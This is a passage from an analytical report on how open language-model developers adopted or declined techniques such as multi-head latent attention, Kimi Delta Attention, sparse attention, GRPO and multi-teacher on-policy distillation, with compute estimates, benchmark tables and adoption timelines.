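The library's dates are also a poor guide to adoption. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, but Hugging Face's *KimiK-2.5, KimiK-2.6, KimiK-2.7* (2026) dates the shared class for these models to 3 July. That was more than five months after K2.5 came out and three weeks after K2.7-Code did. Users did not have to wait for the class, because Moonshot distributed the necessary code with the weights.

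### Why the best settings depend on the chip

Zhipu considered V3's 128 attention heads a poor fit for chips other than NVIDIA's H800. A rough calculation shows why. To generate a token, an MLA layer reads the 576 numbers stored for each earlier token, or 1,152 bytes. Every head uses all 576 to compute a score, then adds 512 of them to a weighted sum. Counting each multiplication and addition separately, this comes to:

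128 heads × (576 + 512) × 2 = 278,528 operations

278,528 ÷ 1,152 = 242 operations per byte

The H800 is a version of NVIDIA's H100 for the Chinese market, with the same speed in this kind of calculation. codepointer puts the H100's speed at about 990 trillion operations per second, and its memory delivers about 3.35 trillion bytes per second. The chip can therefore do 295 operations per byte, so 128 heads keep both the processor and the memory busy. On a chip with the same memory but half the computing speed, computation would be the bottleneck and about 40% of the memory bandwidth would go unused.

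GLM-5 and Kimi K2 both have 64 heads and need only 121 operations per byte, which suits a wider range of chips. Liu also said that fewer heads leave more room for speculative decoding. Checking two tokens in one pass doubles the calculations without requiring the chip to read more of the cache. With 128 heads, this takes 484 operations per byte, well above what an H800 can manage, but with 64 heads it takes 242. Liu warned other developers not to copy K2's settings blindly, because Moonshot's estimates assumed its own type of GPU.

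Zhipu adapted GLM-5 to seven Chinese chip platforms: Huawei Ascend, Moore Threads, Hygon, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Enflame. *GLM-5* describes changes at every level from kernels to serving engines, and reports that the model ran on these platforms from the first day. Kernels tuned for NVIDIA's chips generally need rewriting or retuning for others. Zhipu must have done much of this work before the release, so it may account for some of the 4.4 months between DeepSeek Sparse Attention and GLM-5.

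### The software Moonshot released with Kimi K3

Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) shows how much a kernel can add to a published equation. The core of a simple KDA program takes only three lines of code, but it processes one token at a time. A text of a million tokens needs a million consecutive steps, none of which can use the chip's Tensor Cores, the units that multiply matrices quickly. On an H100, the Tensor Cores do about 990 trillion operations per second, compared with 67 trillion for the general-purpose units. Moonshot's FlashKDA kernels compute the same result but process 16 tokens together, which cuts the consecutive steps to 62,500 and allows them to use the Tensor Cores.

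Moonshot also changed KDA itself to make the kernels faster. KDA fades the layer's stored state with every token, and in Kimi Linear the fading factor could come arbitrarily close to zero. To process several tokens together, the kernel has to divide by the product of their factors, which could give a number too large for the chip's 16-bit format. In K3, no factor can fall below e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, so over 16 tokens the result stays below:

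e^(5 × 16) = e⁸⁰ ≈ 5.5 × 10³⁴

The format can hold numbers up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸. *Kimi K3*, Diogenes's notes on the release, explains that this limit let Moonshot remove a slow special case from the kernel. A developer who copied only the original equation would have missed this improvement.

Moonshot released two other major pieces of software with K3. MoonEP balances the work among the chips that hold the experts, and AgentENV runs the small virtual machines in which the model practised using tools during reinforcement learning. Diogenes counted six engineering projects in the release, all under the permissive MIT or Apache 2.0 licences.

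vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) announced that the serving engine supported K3 on 27 July, the day Moonshot published the weights. On 22 July, about a week after Moonshot announced the model, vLLM (2026) had reported that it was finishing the integration with Moonshot, NVIDIA and AMD. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026) lists tests on three NVIDIA chips and one from AMD. This speed depended on Moonshot's help before the release, so it is weak evidence of how long an outside team would need to support KDA from the paper alone.

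One of the harder problems for vLLM was prefix caching, in which an engine reuses its stored work when two requests begin with the same text. With ordinary attention, the engine can keep the keys and values up to the point where the texts diverge. KDA merges all earlier tokens into one state, so the engine needs a copy saved at or before that point. For K3, codepointer puts the fixed KDA memory at 221.55 MiB or more per request. One saved copy takes as much space as the cache of K3's MLA layers for about 8,400 tokens, so saving one after every token would take too much memory.

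The K3 release came too late to help Upstage and Ant Group train their first KDA models. Both could have started with the code Moonshot published with Kimi Linear, or with flash-linear-attention, an open library that includes KDA. Ant Group's larger, 560-billion-parameter Ling model came out eleven weeks after K3, which might have left enough time to use FlashKDA in pretraining. It is unclear how much other developers have used MoonEP or AgentENV.

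### Staff and licences

Engineers who change employers can bring knowledge that their old company never published, including which experiments failed. Little public evidence shows how much this helped any of these techniques spread, and it can't be determined from a configuration file. Published sources seem to have been enough for K2. Liu's explanation of the design cites DeepSeek's technical report and its public overview of the V3 and R1 serving system. A former DeepSeek engineer might not have known how to combine MLA with Muon anyway, because DeepSeek had not used Muon for V3. Staff movement may matter more for data filtering and other work that technical reports describe only briefly.

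Licences seem to have had little effect on the spread of architectures. They cover a developer's weights and code, but anyone can write a new implementation of a published equation. Moonshot used a modified MIT licence for K2.5 to K2.7-Code and a more restrictive one for K3's weights. Ant Group and Zhipu still released their own KDA models under the MIT licence within a month of K3. Tencent similarly moved from Apache 2.0 for Hy4-preview in August 2026 to its own licence for Hy4 in November. Restrictive terms matter more to a company like Fireworks, which built Ember-1 directly on K3's weights. They could also slow the spread of architectures if developers applied them to kernels, because competitors would then have to write their own.

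## Do post-training recipes spread faster than architecture changes, and why?

New post-training methods spread faster than changes to attention or experts, but only after a developer has shown that they work on a large model. One would expect them to spread faster because they need no new serving kernels. Counted from publication, however, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) took longer to reach a second developer than multi-head latent attention (MLA) did, and on-policy distillation took even longer.

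### Two ways to count

The table shows the time until the first known model from another developer used each technique, measured first from publication and then from the first large-scale demonstration. The second measure treats DeepSeek-V3 as the demonstration for MLA and small experts.

| Technique | Published | Months to first outside model | First large-scale demonstration | Months from there to next outside model |
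|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | February 2024 | At most 7 (Qwen2.5-Math) | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 0.8 (Tülu 3.1) |
| On-policy distillation | 2023 | At least 16 (Qwen3) | MiMo-V2-Flash, January 2026 | 1 (GLM-5) |
| NTK-aware context scaling | June 2023 | 2 (Qwen-7B) | None by its originator | – |
| YaRN | August 2023 | 8 (DeepSeek-V2) | None by its originators | – |
| Fine-grained experts | January 2024 | At most 15 (Qwen3) | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | At most 4 (Qwen3) |
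| MLA | May 2024 | 4 (MiniCPM3-4B) | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 2 (Moonlight) |
| Multi-token prediction, DeepSeek's version | December 2024 | 4 (MiMo-7B) | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 4 (MiMo-7B) |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) | September 2025 | 4.4 (GLM-5) | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, September 2025 | 4.4 (GLM-5) |
| Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) | October 2025 | 8.7 (Solar Open 2) | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 0.3 (Ling 3.0 Flash) |
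| Latent experts | March 2026 | 4.5 (Kimi K3) | Nemotron 3 Super, March 2026 | 4.5 (Kimi K3) |

GRPO looks slow in the third column and very fast in the last. Publication is a poor starting point for comparing it with architecture changes, which often first appear in a large model. DeepSeek had already built a 671-billion-parameter model with DSA when it described the technique. GRPO first appeared in a small mathematics model, where the gain was modest, so readers in 2024 had much less reason to try it than people who read about R1.

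The last column also has a flaw. Its shortest lag is eight days, for KDA, but Ant Group must have chosen KDA long before Moonshot released K3. Because so many developers now release models, another adopter will soon follow almost any demonstration. The 23-day lag for GRPO is better evidence, since Ai2 was still using the older PPO method two months before R1.

### How on-policy distillation works

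Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Usually the student learns from text that the teacher wrote. It then gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, which lead it into situations the teacher's text never contains. In on-policy distillation the student writes the answer, and the teacher reads it and scores every token:

advantage = ln(teacher's probability / student's probability)

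If the student gives a token a probability of 40% and the teacher gives it 2%, the advantage is ln(0.02/0.40) = −3.0, so training makes that token less likely. If the teacher's probability is twice the student's, the advantage is +0.69. GRPO instead gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

A developer that already runs GRPO has little to change. Xiaomi's *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces only the calculation of the advantage. Zhipu also reduced the number of answers per question from 32 to 1, because the method doesn't need to compare answers.

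*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains a weakness of the simple version. A low score makes the student's token less likely without identifying a better one, and a good alternative that the student almost never writes gets little direct reinforcement. DeepSeek therefore compares the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this makes training more stable but requires more computation.

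### From Qwen3 to Kimi K3

Song and Zheng trace on-policy distillation to two 2023 papers, MiniLLM and GKD. Alibaba used it to train the smaller Qwen3 models of April 2025, with a larger model as the teacher. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article by the American AI company Thinking Machines, quotes Alibaba's results for an 8-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours.

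Xiaomi found a new use for the method in January 2026. Training a model on one skill often makes it worse at another, so Xiaomi trained a separate specialist for each field, then used them to teach a single student. The specialists were the same size as the student and started from the same checkpoint. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the student rose from 67.8% to 73.4%, just below its teacher's 74.2%. But according to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the student scored only 45.4% on BrowseComp, a web research test, compared with its teacher's 51.7%, and its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

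Other developers soon reported using several teachers:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Months after MiMo-V2-Flash's report | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | February | 1 | Checkpoints from its own earlier training stages |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 (NVIDIA) | March | 2 | Models from different training stages |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April | 3 | More than ten specialists |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | June | 5 | More than ten specialists, in two rounds |
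| Solar Open 2 (Upstage) | July | 6 | Twelve specialists |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July | 6 | Nine specialists |

Xu gives the date for Nemotron-Cascade 2, and Diogenes gives the number of teachers for Kimi K3. Moonshot divided those teachers by field and by how long the model should reason.

Zhipu probably did not get the idea from Xiaomi's report, since it followed only a month later. It could have started from Qwen3 or the Thinking Machines article. It also used the method differently, to recover skills that had faded during successive stages of reinforcement learning. *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (2026) puts Nemotron-Cascade 2 in the same category as GLM-5. If these two models are excluded, the first developer to follow Xiaomi was DeepSeek, after three months.

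Lambert and Timbers (2026) note in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* that for V3.2, DeepSeek had already trained six specialist models and merged them by training one model on their written answers. For V4, it only had to replace the merging step.

Including later adopters reduces the effect of a single quick follower. The next table counts developers other than the originator, starting from the date of publication.

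| Technique | Months to first | Months to third | Months to fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| DSA | 4.4 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| Multi-token prediction, DeepSeek's version | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| MLA | 4 | 16 | 21 |
| KDA | 8.7 | 9.9 | Not yet |
| Latent experts | 4.5 | 8 | Not yet |

Multi-teacher distillation spread much faster than the other techniques, including DSA, KDA and latent experts, which came out within about four months of it. A general speed-up in 2026 therefore probably doesn't explain its lead. Under the stricter definition that leaves out GLM-5 and Nemotron-Cascade 2, it reached its third and fourth outside developers in the sixth month, still sooner than any of the others. A shared need may explain some of this speed, since many developers were training for mathematics, programming and tool use at once and had run into the same conflicts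 between skills.

### What a trial costs

Pretraining takes about six operations per token for every parameter the model uses: two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections. With the figures in *Kimi K2*, 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, this comes to:

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations

Training on that many tokens at DeepSeek-V3's speed would take about 2.8 million chip-hours, more than 150 times as many as Alibaba's reinforcement learning run used. The ratio is approximate because the chips may differ.

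However, this comparison overstates post-training's advantage, because nobody starts testing an attention design by pretraining a trillion-parameter model. The next table compares actual trials. Where the number of tokens is known, it uses the same rule as before. That rule omits the computation in attention itself, so it understates the compute needed to train on long texts. The figure for Qwen3 assumes chips no faster than NVIDIA's H100, running at full speed.

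| Trial | Operations |
|---|---|
| One of Su Jianlin's comparisons of attention designs (0.9 billion parameters) | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Thinking Machines' on-policy distillation run (8 billion parameters) | 1.7 × 10²⁰ |
| Adapting GLM-5 to DSA | 4.8 × 10²¹ |
| One of Zhipu's trials of other attention variants (9 billion parameters) | 1.0 × 10²² |
| Alibaba's reinforcement learning run for Qwen3 (8 billion parameters) | At most 6.4 × 10²² |
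| Kimi K2's pretraining | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |

Su's test of an attention design took half as many operations as the distillation run, so first trials of both architecture changes and post-training recipes take little compute. Small trials of either kind can mislead, however. Muon made attention scores grow out of control only in Moonshot's larger models, and GRPO's modest gain at 7 billion parameters gave little indication of how well R1 would perform.

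The larger difference is in how much compute it takes to try an idea at full size. R1-Zero's training produced about 5.3 million answers. If they had averaged 32,768 tokens, the limit for the first part of the run, then generating and training on them would have taken about 5 × 10²² operations, or 1.6% of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. Attention over such long answers might triple that. Even then, a developer could run the full experiment about twenty times with the compute used for one pretraining run.

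### How often developers get a chance to change

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and its next newly pretrained flagship, V4, 16 months later. In the same period it introduced four new post-training recipes, for R1, V3.1, V3.2 and V4. At a random moment in those 16 months, the next pretrained flagship was eight months away on average, and the next recipe about two and a half. The real gap for new ideas is wider, because DeepSeek had to settle V4's architecture well before releasing it.

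More frequent opportunities don't guarantee faster adoption, as Moonshot's three Kimi K2 updates without DSA show.

Failures are also easier to recover from in post-training. If a specialist's training goes wrong, the developer can return to the shared checkpoint and repeat that part while the other specialists continue. Ma and colleagues consider this independence one of the method's main advantages, and Lambert and Timbers point out that it makes the work easier to divide among teams. A pretrained model's attention is much harder to replace. Multi-token prediction is an architecture change that developers have to choose during pretraining, but they can remove the module afterwards. It reached its fifth outside developer seven months sooner than MLA, which suggests that being able to undo a decision helps architecture changes spread too.

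### Software, base models and benchmarks

R1 has the same architecture as V3, so inference engines that could serve V3 could also serve R1. KDA, an architecture change, needed new kernels and a new way of reusing stored prompts. But post-training can also require difficult software, though users never see it. Upstage had twelve teacher models of 250 billion parameters each, too many to fit in its GPUs' memory together. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), Upstage kept one teacher in GPU memory and swapped in the others from ordinary memory as needed. Xiaomi ran each teacher as a separate service that scored finished answers while the student model was still generating others, so the scoring added almost no time.

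Open libraries spare smaller groups much of this work. Three of the best known are TRL (from Hugging Face), verl (which began at ByteDance) and OpenRLHF. ByteDance built the published code for its GRPO variant DAPO on verl, and Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) notes that TRL supports the main forms of distillation. Large developers depend less on such libraries; Zhipu, for example, trains with its own framework, slime. A lack of library support is also a weak explanation for GRPO's quiet first year, because GRPO is simpler than PPO, which developers were already using.

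Public base models probably mattered more to the early R1 replications, nearly all of which started from Qwen2.5. Ma and colleagues also used a public Qwen3 model, with 30 billion parameters, to compare ways of combining three skills. They scored each method from 0, the student's starting level, to 1, the level of the specialists. Multi-teacher distillation scored 0.94, and ordinary reinforcement learning on all three skills together scored 0.88. The comparison appeared in June 2026, after Zhipu, NVIDIA and DeepSeek had adopted multi-teacher distillation, so it can't have persuaded them to use it. Public weights can help architecture changes spread too. The hobbyists who extended LLaMA's context needed only the model and a few lines of code.

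Developers can quickly test post-training changes on benchmarks. Thinking Machines, for example, raised a model's AIME 2024 score from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. A new attention design is harder to evaluate because it is usually meant to save memory without making the model worse. Success means the scores don't change, and a developer needs many tests, including some on long texts, to be confident that nothing has broken. Quick scores can also be misleading, as the retests of small models that followed R1 showed.

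### Where the pattern breaks down

Some architecture changes spread quickly. NTK-aware scaling reached Qwen-7B in two months, and DSA reached GLM-5 in less than five. A developer can test either one on a model it already has. With DSA, however, *GLM-5* reports that reinforcement learning broke down after a few steps when the software that selected tokens did not always select the same ones for the same input. Zhipu solved this with a slower but consistent routine, and stopped training the indexer during reinforcement learning.

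Developers can also quickly drop an idea that is easy to test. For R1, DeepSeek tried process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps, and tree search, but neither succeeded. Both work with an existing model and ordinary mathematics benchmarks, yet neither appears in any recipe from R1 onwards that Lambert and Timbers summarise. On-policy distillation revives part of the idea behind process reward models. Thinking Machines compares the two because both give feedback throughout an answer, but on-policy distillation takes its feedback from a teacher model's probabilities and needs no separately trained reward model.

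The compute needed for a decisive trial therefore explains the lags better than the stage of training does. NTK-aware scaling and DSA could be tested on a finished model with little compute and had short minimum lags, as GRPO did after R1. Using KDA or MLA in a flagship required new pretraining, and the lags were about nine to fourteen months. But needing little compute was not enough to make a technique spread quickly. Developers could have tried GRPO and on-policy distillation with little compute for a year or more before these techniques spread, and most developers took about a year to use DSA.

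An expensive post-training method would be a better test. Xiaomi's reinforcement learning for agents may be one. It used about 320,000 tasks, and the programming tasks alone needed a system that could run more than 10,000 isolated environments at once. If other developers took as long to match this as they took to adopt KDA, cost would be the more likely explanation. Xiaomi's report describes the system, but there is little public evidence of when competitors built anything comparable.

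### Gaps in the record

Developers document post-training less fully than architecture, and outsiders can't fill the gaps from configuration files. DeepSeek published no full report for V3.1. Kimi K3's abstract mentions reinforcement learning but not distillation, although *MOPD-Router* (2026), a paper on assigning questions to teachers, lists K3 among the models that use distillation. Hugging Face could only infer that Google used some distillation for Gemma 4, because its recipe was similar to Gemma 3's.

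Lambert and Timbers found no mention of multi-teacher distillation for Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Moonshot may not have used it yet, or may have used it without reporting it. Unreported use would make post-training methods seem to spread more slowly than they do. Grouping different methods under one name has the opposite effect. For example, counting GLM-5's repair of lost skills as the same technique as Xiaomi's merging of specialists shortens the first lag from three months to one.

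## Which published innovations did open developers decline, and why?

Nine of the 17 model families examined for multi-head latent attention (MLA) had not used it 31 months after its publication. A developer that doesn't use a technique may have tested it and found the results disappointing, may prefer its own design, may never have tried it, or may adopt it later. Zhipu and MiniMax have published the most detailed tests that led to a technique's rejection. Within eight months of releasing models without the rejected techniques, both companies were using closely related ones.

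### What Zhipu rejected for GLM-5

Zhipu compared several ways to reduce the computation for long texts. It started from a 9-billion-parameter model with grouped-query attention (GQA) and replaced the full attention in half of its 40 layers. Some versions used sliding windows of 4,096 tokens, and others used Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention. Zhipu then trained each version on 190 billion more tokens. The table gives the scores that *GLM-5* reports at 128,000 tokens. RULER tests several long-text skills, HELMET-ICL tests learning from examples in the prompt, and RepoQA tests finding code.

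| Attention in half the layers | RULER | HELMET-ICL | RepoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention (original model) | 75.3 | 77.4 | 65.8 |
| Sliding windows in every other layer | 44.9 | 63.5 | 39.3 |
| Sliding windows in layers chosen by a search | 69.6 | 74.6 | 51.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 64.0 | 74.8 | 56.2 |
| SimpleGDN, Zhipu's simplified version | 67.0 | 81.8 | 58.5 |

Most of the 30-point loss on RULER came from choosing the layers blindly. When Zhipu searched for the layers that could best do without full attention, the loss fell to 5.7 points. The extra training also used texts of only 64,000 tokens, half the length of the test. When tested at 64,000 tokens, the version with searched layers scored only 1.6 points below the original.

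SimpleGDN reuses the trained query, key and value weights directly and adds no parameters. It beat the original on HELMET-ICL but, like the others, was worse at finding details in long texts. Zhipu instead chose DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), which did about as well as full attention in Zhipu's tests.

These results are evidence against converting a finished model to these layers, but much weaker evidence about models trained with them from the start. Six months after GLM-5, Zhipu used Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a close relative of Gated DeltaNet, in most layers of GLM-5.3-Flash. Raschka also lists GLM-5.4, from November 2026, among the models that mix local and global attention layers. Zhipu therefore returned to both rejected approaches within nine months of GLM-5.

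### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

MiniMax-Text-01, a large model that MiniMax released in January 2025, used a form of linear attention called Lightning Attention, which keeps a fixed-size state and fades older information at a preset rate. *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025) explains that this made Lightning Attention poor at retrieving details, so MiniMax used full attention in every eighth layer. The model was competitive with GPT-4o when it came out, but in October 2025 MiniMax released M2 with full attention in every layer.

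Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, wrote in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (MiniMax, 2025) that M2 used full attention mainly because MiniMax could not reliably measure what it lost by using less attention. The earlier hybrid had matched full attention on popular benchmarks such as MMLU and MATH, but larger versions were clearly worse at reasoning that combines several pieces of information. MiniMax designed new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. It still didn't know whether those tests would predict performance in an even larger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses it had not found.

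The other reason was software. Linear attention was more sensitive to rounding errors than full attention, and MiniMax had serious precision problems during reinforcement learning for M1. MiniMax also lacked good ways to reuse stored prompts and to combine linear attention with speculative decoding. Sun thought these problems were solvable, and nine months later vLLM found a way to reuse prompts for Kimi K3.

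MiniMax also tried sliding windows for M2. It converted partly trained models and continued pretraining them for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. A trillion tokens is about 3% of M2's whole pretraining, so this was a serious attempt. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares one version with full attention:

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
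| RULER, several queries, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, several queries, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| RULER, finding common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, finding common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| MTOB, translation into English with a grammar book in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |

Anyone who tested only short texts would have missed the damage. After further training on example answers, the version with sliding windows also scored lower on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair (50.2 against 54.7). It did better on a few shorter tasks.

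Sun's explanation was that some attention heads learn early in pretraining to retrieve facts or continue patterns from far back in the text. A sliding window keeps these heads from reaching that distant text, and later training can hardly shift their functions to other heads. MiniMax could have kept full attention for the heads it identified, but finding all of them was nearly impossible.

Many people read MiniMax's post as proof that efficient attention fails in large models, but tscholak (2025) objected in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that MiniMax had not said that. The post didn't put Ant Group off for long, if at all. Its trillion-parameter Ling 2.5, released less than four months later, used Lightning Attention in most of its layers.

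### Why Xiaomi got the opposite result

Xiaomi tested sliding-window attention for MiMo-V2-Flash and found that it could beat full attention. Xiaomi trained its 32-billion-parameter test models with sliding windows from the start and gave them an "attention sink", a learned number that OpenAI had used in gpt-oss.

Ordinary attention weights have to add up to 1, so a head must attend to something even if nothing in its window is useful. The sink adds a term to the sum by which the layer divides:

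weight of token j = exp(score of j) / (exp(sink) + sum of exp(score) over all visible tokens)

If two tokens both have a score of zero, each normally gets a weight of 0.5. If exp(sink) is 2, each gets 1/(2 + 1 + 1) = 0.25, and the remaining half of the attention goes to no token.

According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, a 128-token window without the sink lowered the MMLU score from 57.3 to 54.9, while adding the sink raised it to 58.3. On MRCR, a long-text test of telling similar passages apart, full attention scored 32.5, a 128-token window 34.4 and a 512-token window 19.6. Xiaomi suspects that a very small window forces a clearer division of labour, in which the global layers handle all distant text.

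Sun denied that missing attention sinks had caused MiniMax's problem. The likelier explanation is that Xiaomi's models could learn from the beginning which layers should retrieve distant information. Test length may also matter, because Xiaomi extended its test models to 32,768 tokens, and MiniMax also saw no loss on RULER at about that length. The finished MiMo-V2-Flash retrieved facts almost perfectly at up to 256,000 tokens, but Xiaomi had no full-attention version to compare it with, and MiniMax had lost most on a different task.

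### MiniMax's return to sparse attention

Eight months after M2, MiniMax changed direction again. Tan and colleagues report that M3 uses its own sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers. An indexer divides the earlier text into 128-token blocks and picks 16, so the main attention reads at most 2,048 tokens. The indexer can pick different blocks for each group of query heads.

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which Sun co-wrote, tested the method in models with 109 billion parameters. The team trained one model with full attention and one with sparse attention, each on 3 trillion tokens. They also converted a full-attention model to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 400 billion.

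| Test | Full attention | Sparse from the start | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

After more training on long texts, the converted model scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, compared with 72.0 for full attention. The conversion probably worked better than sliding windows because the indexer can still select distant blocks, so heads that retrieve old information keep access to it.

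MiniMax had also dealt with much of its objection about software. Sparse attention keeps ordinary keys and values, so existing programs are easier to reuse than with linear attention. Lai and colleagues wrote their own kernels, which processed prompts of a million tokens 14.2 times as fast as full attention and generated text 7.6 times as fast. The method reduced attention computation by a factor of 28.4, so some of the theoretical gain was still lost in practice.

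The original concern about evaluation remains. These tests are larger and more varied than those that misled MiniMax in 2024, but M3 has 428 billion parameters, about four times as many as the test models. MiniMax has not returned to linear attention in M3 or M3.1-Flash.

### Companies that kept GQA

Alibaba, MiniMax, Xiaomi, Google and Meta all kept GQA instead of switching to MLA. None appears to have published a direct test that explains why. Their designs suggest that most had found another way to shrink the KV cache.

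MiMo-V2-Flash has 48 layers, of which only nine attend to the whole text. With 4 key-value heads in each of these, its growing cache comes to:

9 layers × 4 heads × (192 + 128) numbers × 2 bytes = 23,040 bytes, or 22.5 KiB per token

Xiaomi's model needs a third as much key-value cache per token as Kimi K2 does with multi-head latent attention (MLA). Xiaomi could reduce this to about 10 KiB per token by using MLA in the model's nine global layers, but that would save only about 1.5 GiB for a text of 131,072 tokens. In a model like Kimi K2, which has full attention in every layer, MLA saves about 22 GiB at the same length.

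The same reasoning applies to Alibaba, whose 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 uses GQA in only a quarter of its layers and Gated DeltaNet in the rest. Google's Gemma 4 31B and Meta's Muse Spark Open both use sliding windows in many layers. This reasoning doesn't explain MiniMax's M2, which used GQA in every layer. Lai and colleagues came closest to giving a reason. They described GQA as the basis of most leading open models, which should make their sparse attention easy for others to use.

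MLA can also take more memory per chip than GQA when several chips divide up a model's attention heads. If eight chips split the heads of a model with 8-group GQA, each chip stores only one group's keys and values, or 256 numbers per token and layer. MLA has a single latent for all heads, so each chip often needs its own copy, as *Speed Always Wins* (2025) points out. Each copy takes 576 numbers per token and layer, more than twice as many. Operators can avoid the copies by giving each chip different users' requests, but this makes serving more complicated.

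Tan and colleagues found in their survey that the range of attention designs has widened. They count a model as a hybrid if it combines different kinds of attention or memory, such as sliding-window and global attention.

| Period | Classified releases | Hybrids | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024–2025 | 25 | 9 | 36% |
| 2026, to 22 September | 27 | 17 | 63% |

Tan and colleagues hand-picked these releases, so the percentages are rough. Even in a random sample of this size, the rise from 36% to 63% would be only borderline evidence of a trend. Still, the increase fits the individual cases. Nine of the 11 high-performing open models they examined in September 2026 were hybrids, and all 11 could still look up individual earlier tokens in at least some layers. Tan and colleagues argue that the designs coexist because they save different resources. If so, many developers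 that don't use MLA may never need it.

### Ideas that few developers tried

Most published changes to language models never reach a flagship model. In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested a large collection of them with the same code and training setup. Most brought no meaningful improvement, and many of those that did were minor or had been developed in the codebase used for the tests. The models were small by today's standards, but several of the changes that helped later became common, including gated feed-forward networks, a simpler normalisation method called RMSNorm and mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers.

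Mixture-of-depths reduces a model's computation by letting some tokens skip some layers. In those layers, a router selects which tokens to process. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that such models could match ordinary ones with the same training computation and generate text up to 50% faster. It tested models with up to about 3 billion parameters. No large open model is known to use the method in its original form. One obstacle is that the router compares all tokens, including later ones that don't exist yet during generation. Meituan used a related idea in the 560-billion-parameter LongCat-Flash, which can send tokens to "experts" that do nothing.

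The best-known version of Microsoft's BitNet trains models in which every weight is −1, 0 or 1, so each takes about 1.6 bits instead of the usual 16. Microsoft claimed in 2024 that these models matched ordinary ones from 3 billion parameters upwards. Its own open model of 2025 had only 2 billion, and the largest well-known models with such weights have about 10 billion. Current chips gain little speed from such weights, and developers can get much of the memory saving by storing weights in 4 bits, as OpenAI did for the experts in gpt-oss.

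Differential attention has spread further. It computes two sets of attention weights and subtracts part of one from the other, to cancel attention to irrelevant text. Suppose a useful token gets 0.50 in the first set and 0.10 in the second, while an irrelevant one gets 0.10 in both. Subtracting 80% of the second set leaves 0.42 and 0.02. Researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University claimed in 2024 that a model with differential attention could match an ordinary one with about 65% of the parameters or training tokens.

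The largest model known to use differential attention is Motif 3, a 314-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company Motif Technologies. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a version combined with MLA that uses 64 heads for the main attention and only 16 for the part it subtracts. In a test with about 10 billion parameters, this version reached a given loss with 9.2% fewer tokens than MLA alone. That saving is useful but far below the original claim of about 35%. The two comparisons used different baselines, so the gap doesn't prove that the benefit shrinks in larger models, but it may help explain why few other developers have adopted the technique.

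### Hyper-connections

Hyper-connections looked like another neglected idea until 2026. Researchers at ByteDance posted the method as a preprint in September 2024 and published it formally in 2025. It changes the residual connection, the direct path by which each layer adds its output to the vector it received. Instead of one vector per token, the model carries several in parallel, called streams. If X contains the streams and F is the layer, the update is:

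new X = MX + wF(rX)

Here r combines the streams into one input for the layer, w distributes the layer's output among the streams, and M mixes the old streams together. *Depth Memory* (2026) explains that the model computes all three from the streams.

Mixing the streams in every layer can make a deep model unstable. If each of 100 mixing steps enlarged the signal by 5%, the signal would end up 131 times as large. DeepSeek published a constrained version, mHC, around the start of 2026. It allows no negative numbers in the mixing matrix M and makes every row and column add up to 1, so mixing cannot change the streams' total. For example, if M keeps 90% of each of two streams and exchanges the other 10%, the values 3 and 1 become 2.8 and 1.2, which still add up to 4.

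DeepSeek used mHC in V4 in April 2026. Two other developers released models with hyper-connections that August. Raschka observes in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* that GLM-5.3-Flash uses four streams in the style of V4, while Tencent's Hy4-preview uses a different version. Both models came out 23 months after the original hyper-connections preprint but only four months after V4. That would have left little time for pretraining, so the developers probably started before V4's release, working from DeepSeek's paper or their own experiments. A count of adoptions in March 2026 would have shown hardly any sign that the idea was about to spread.

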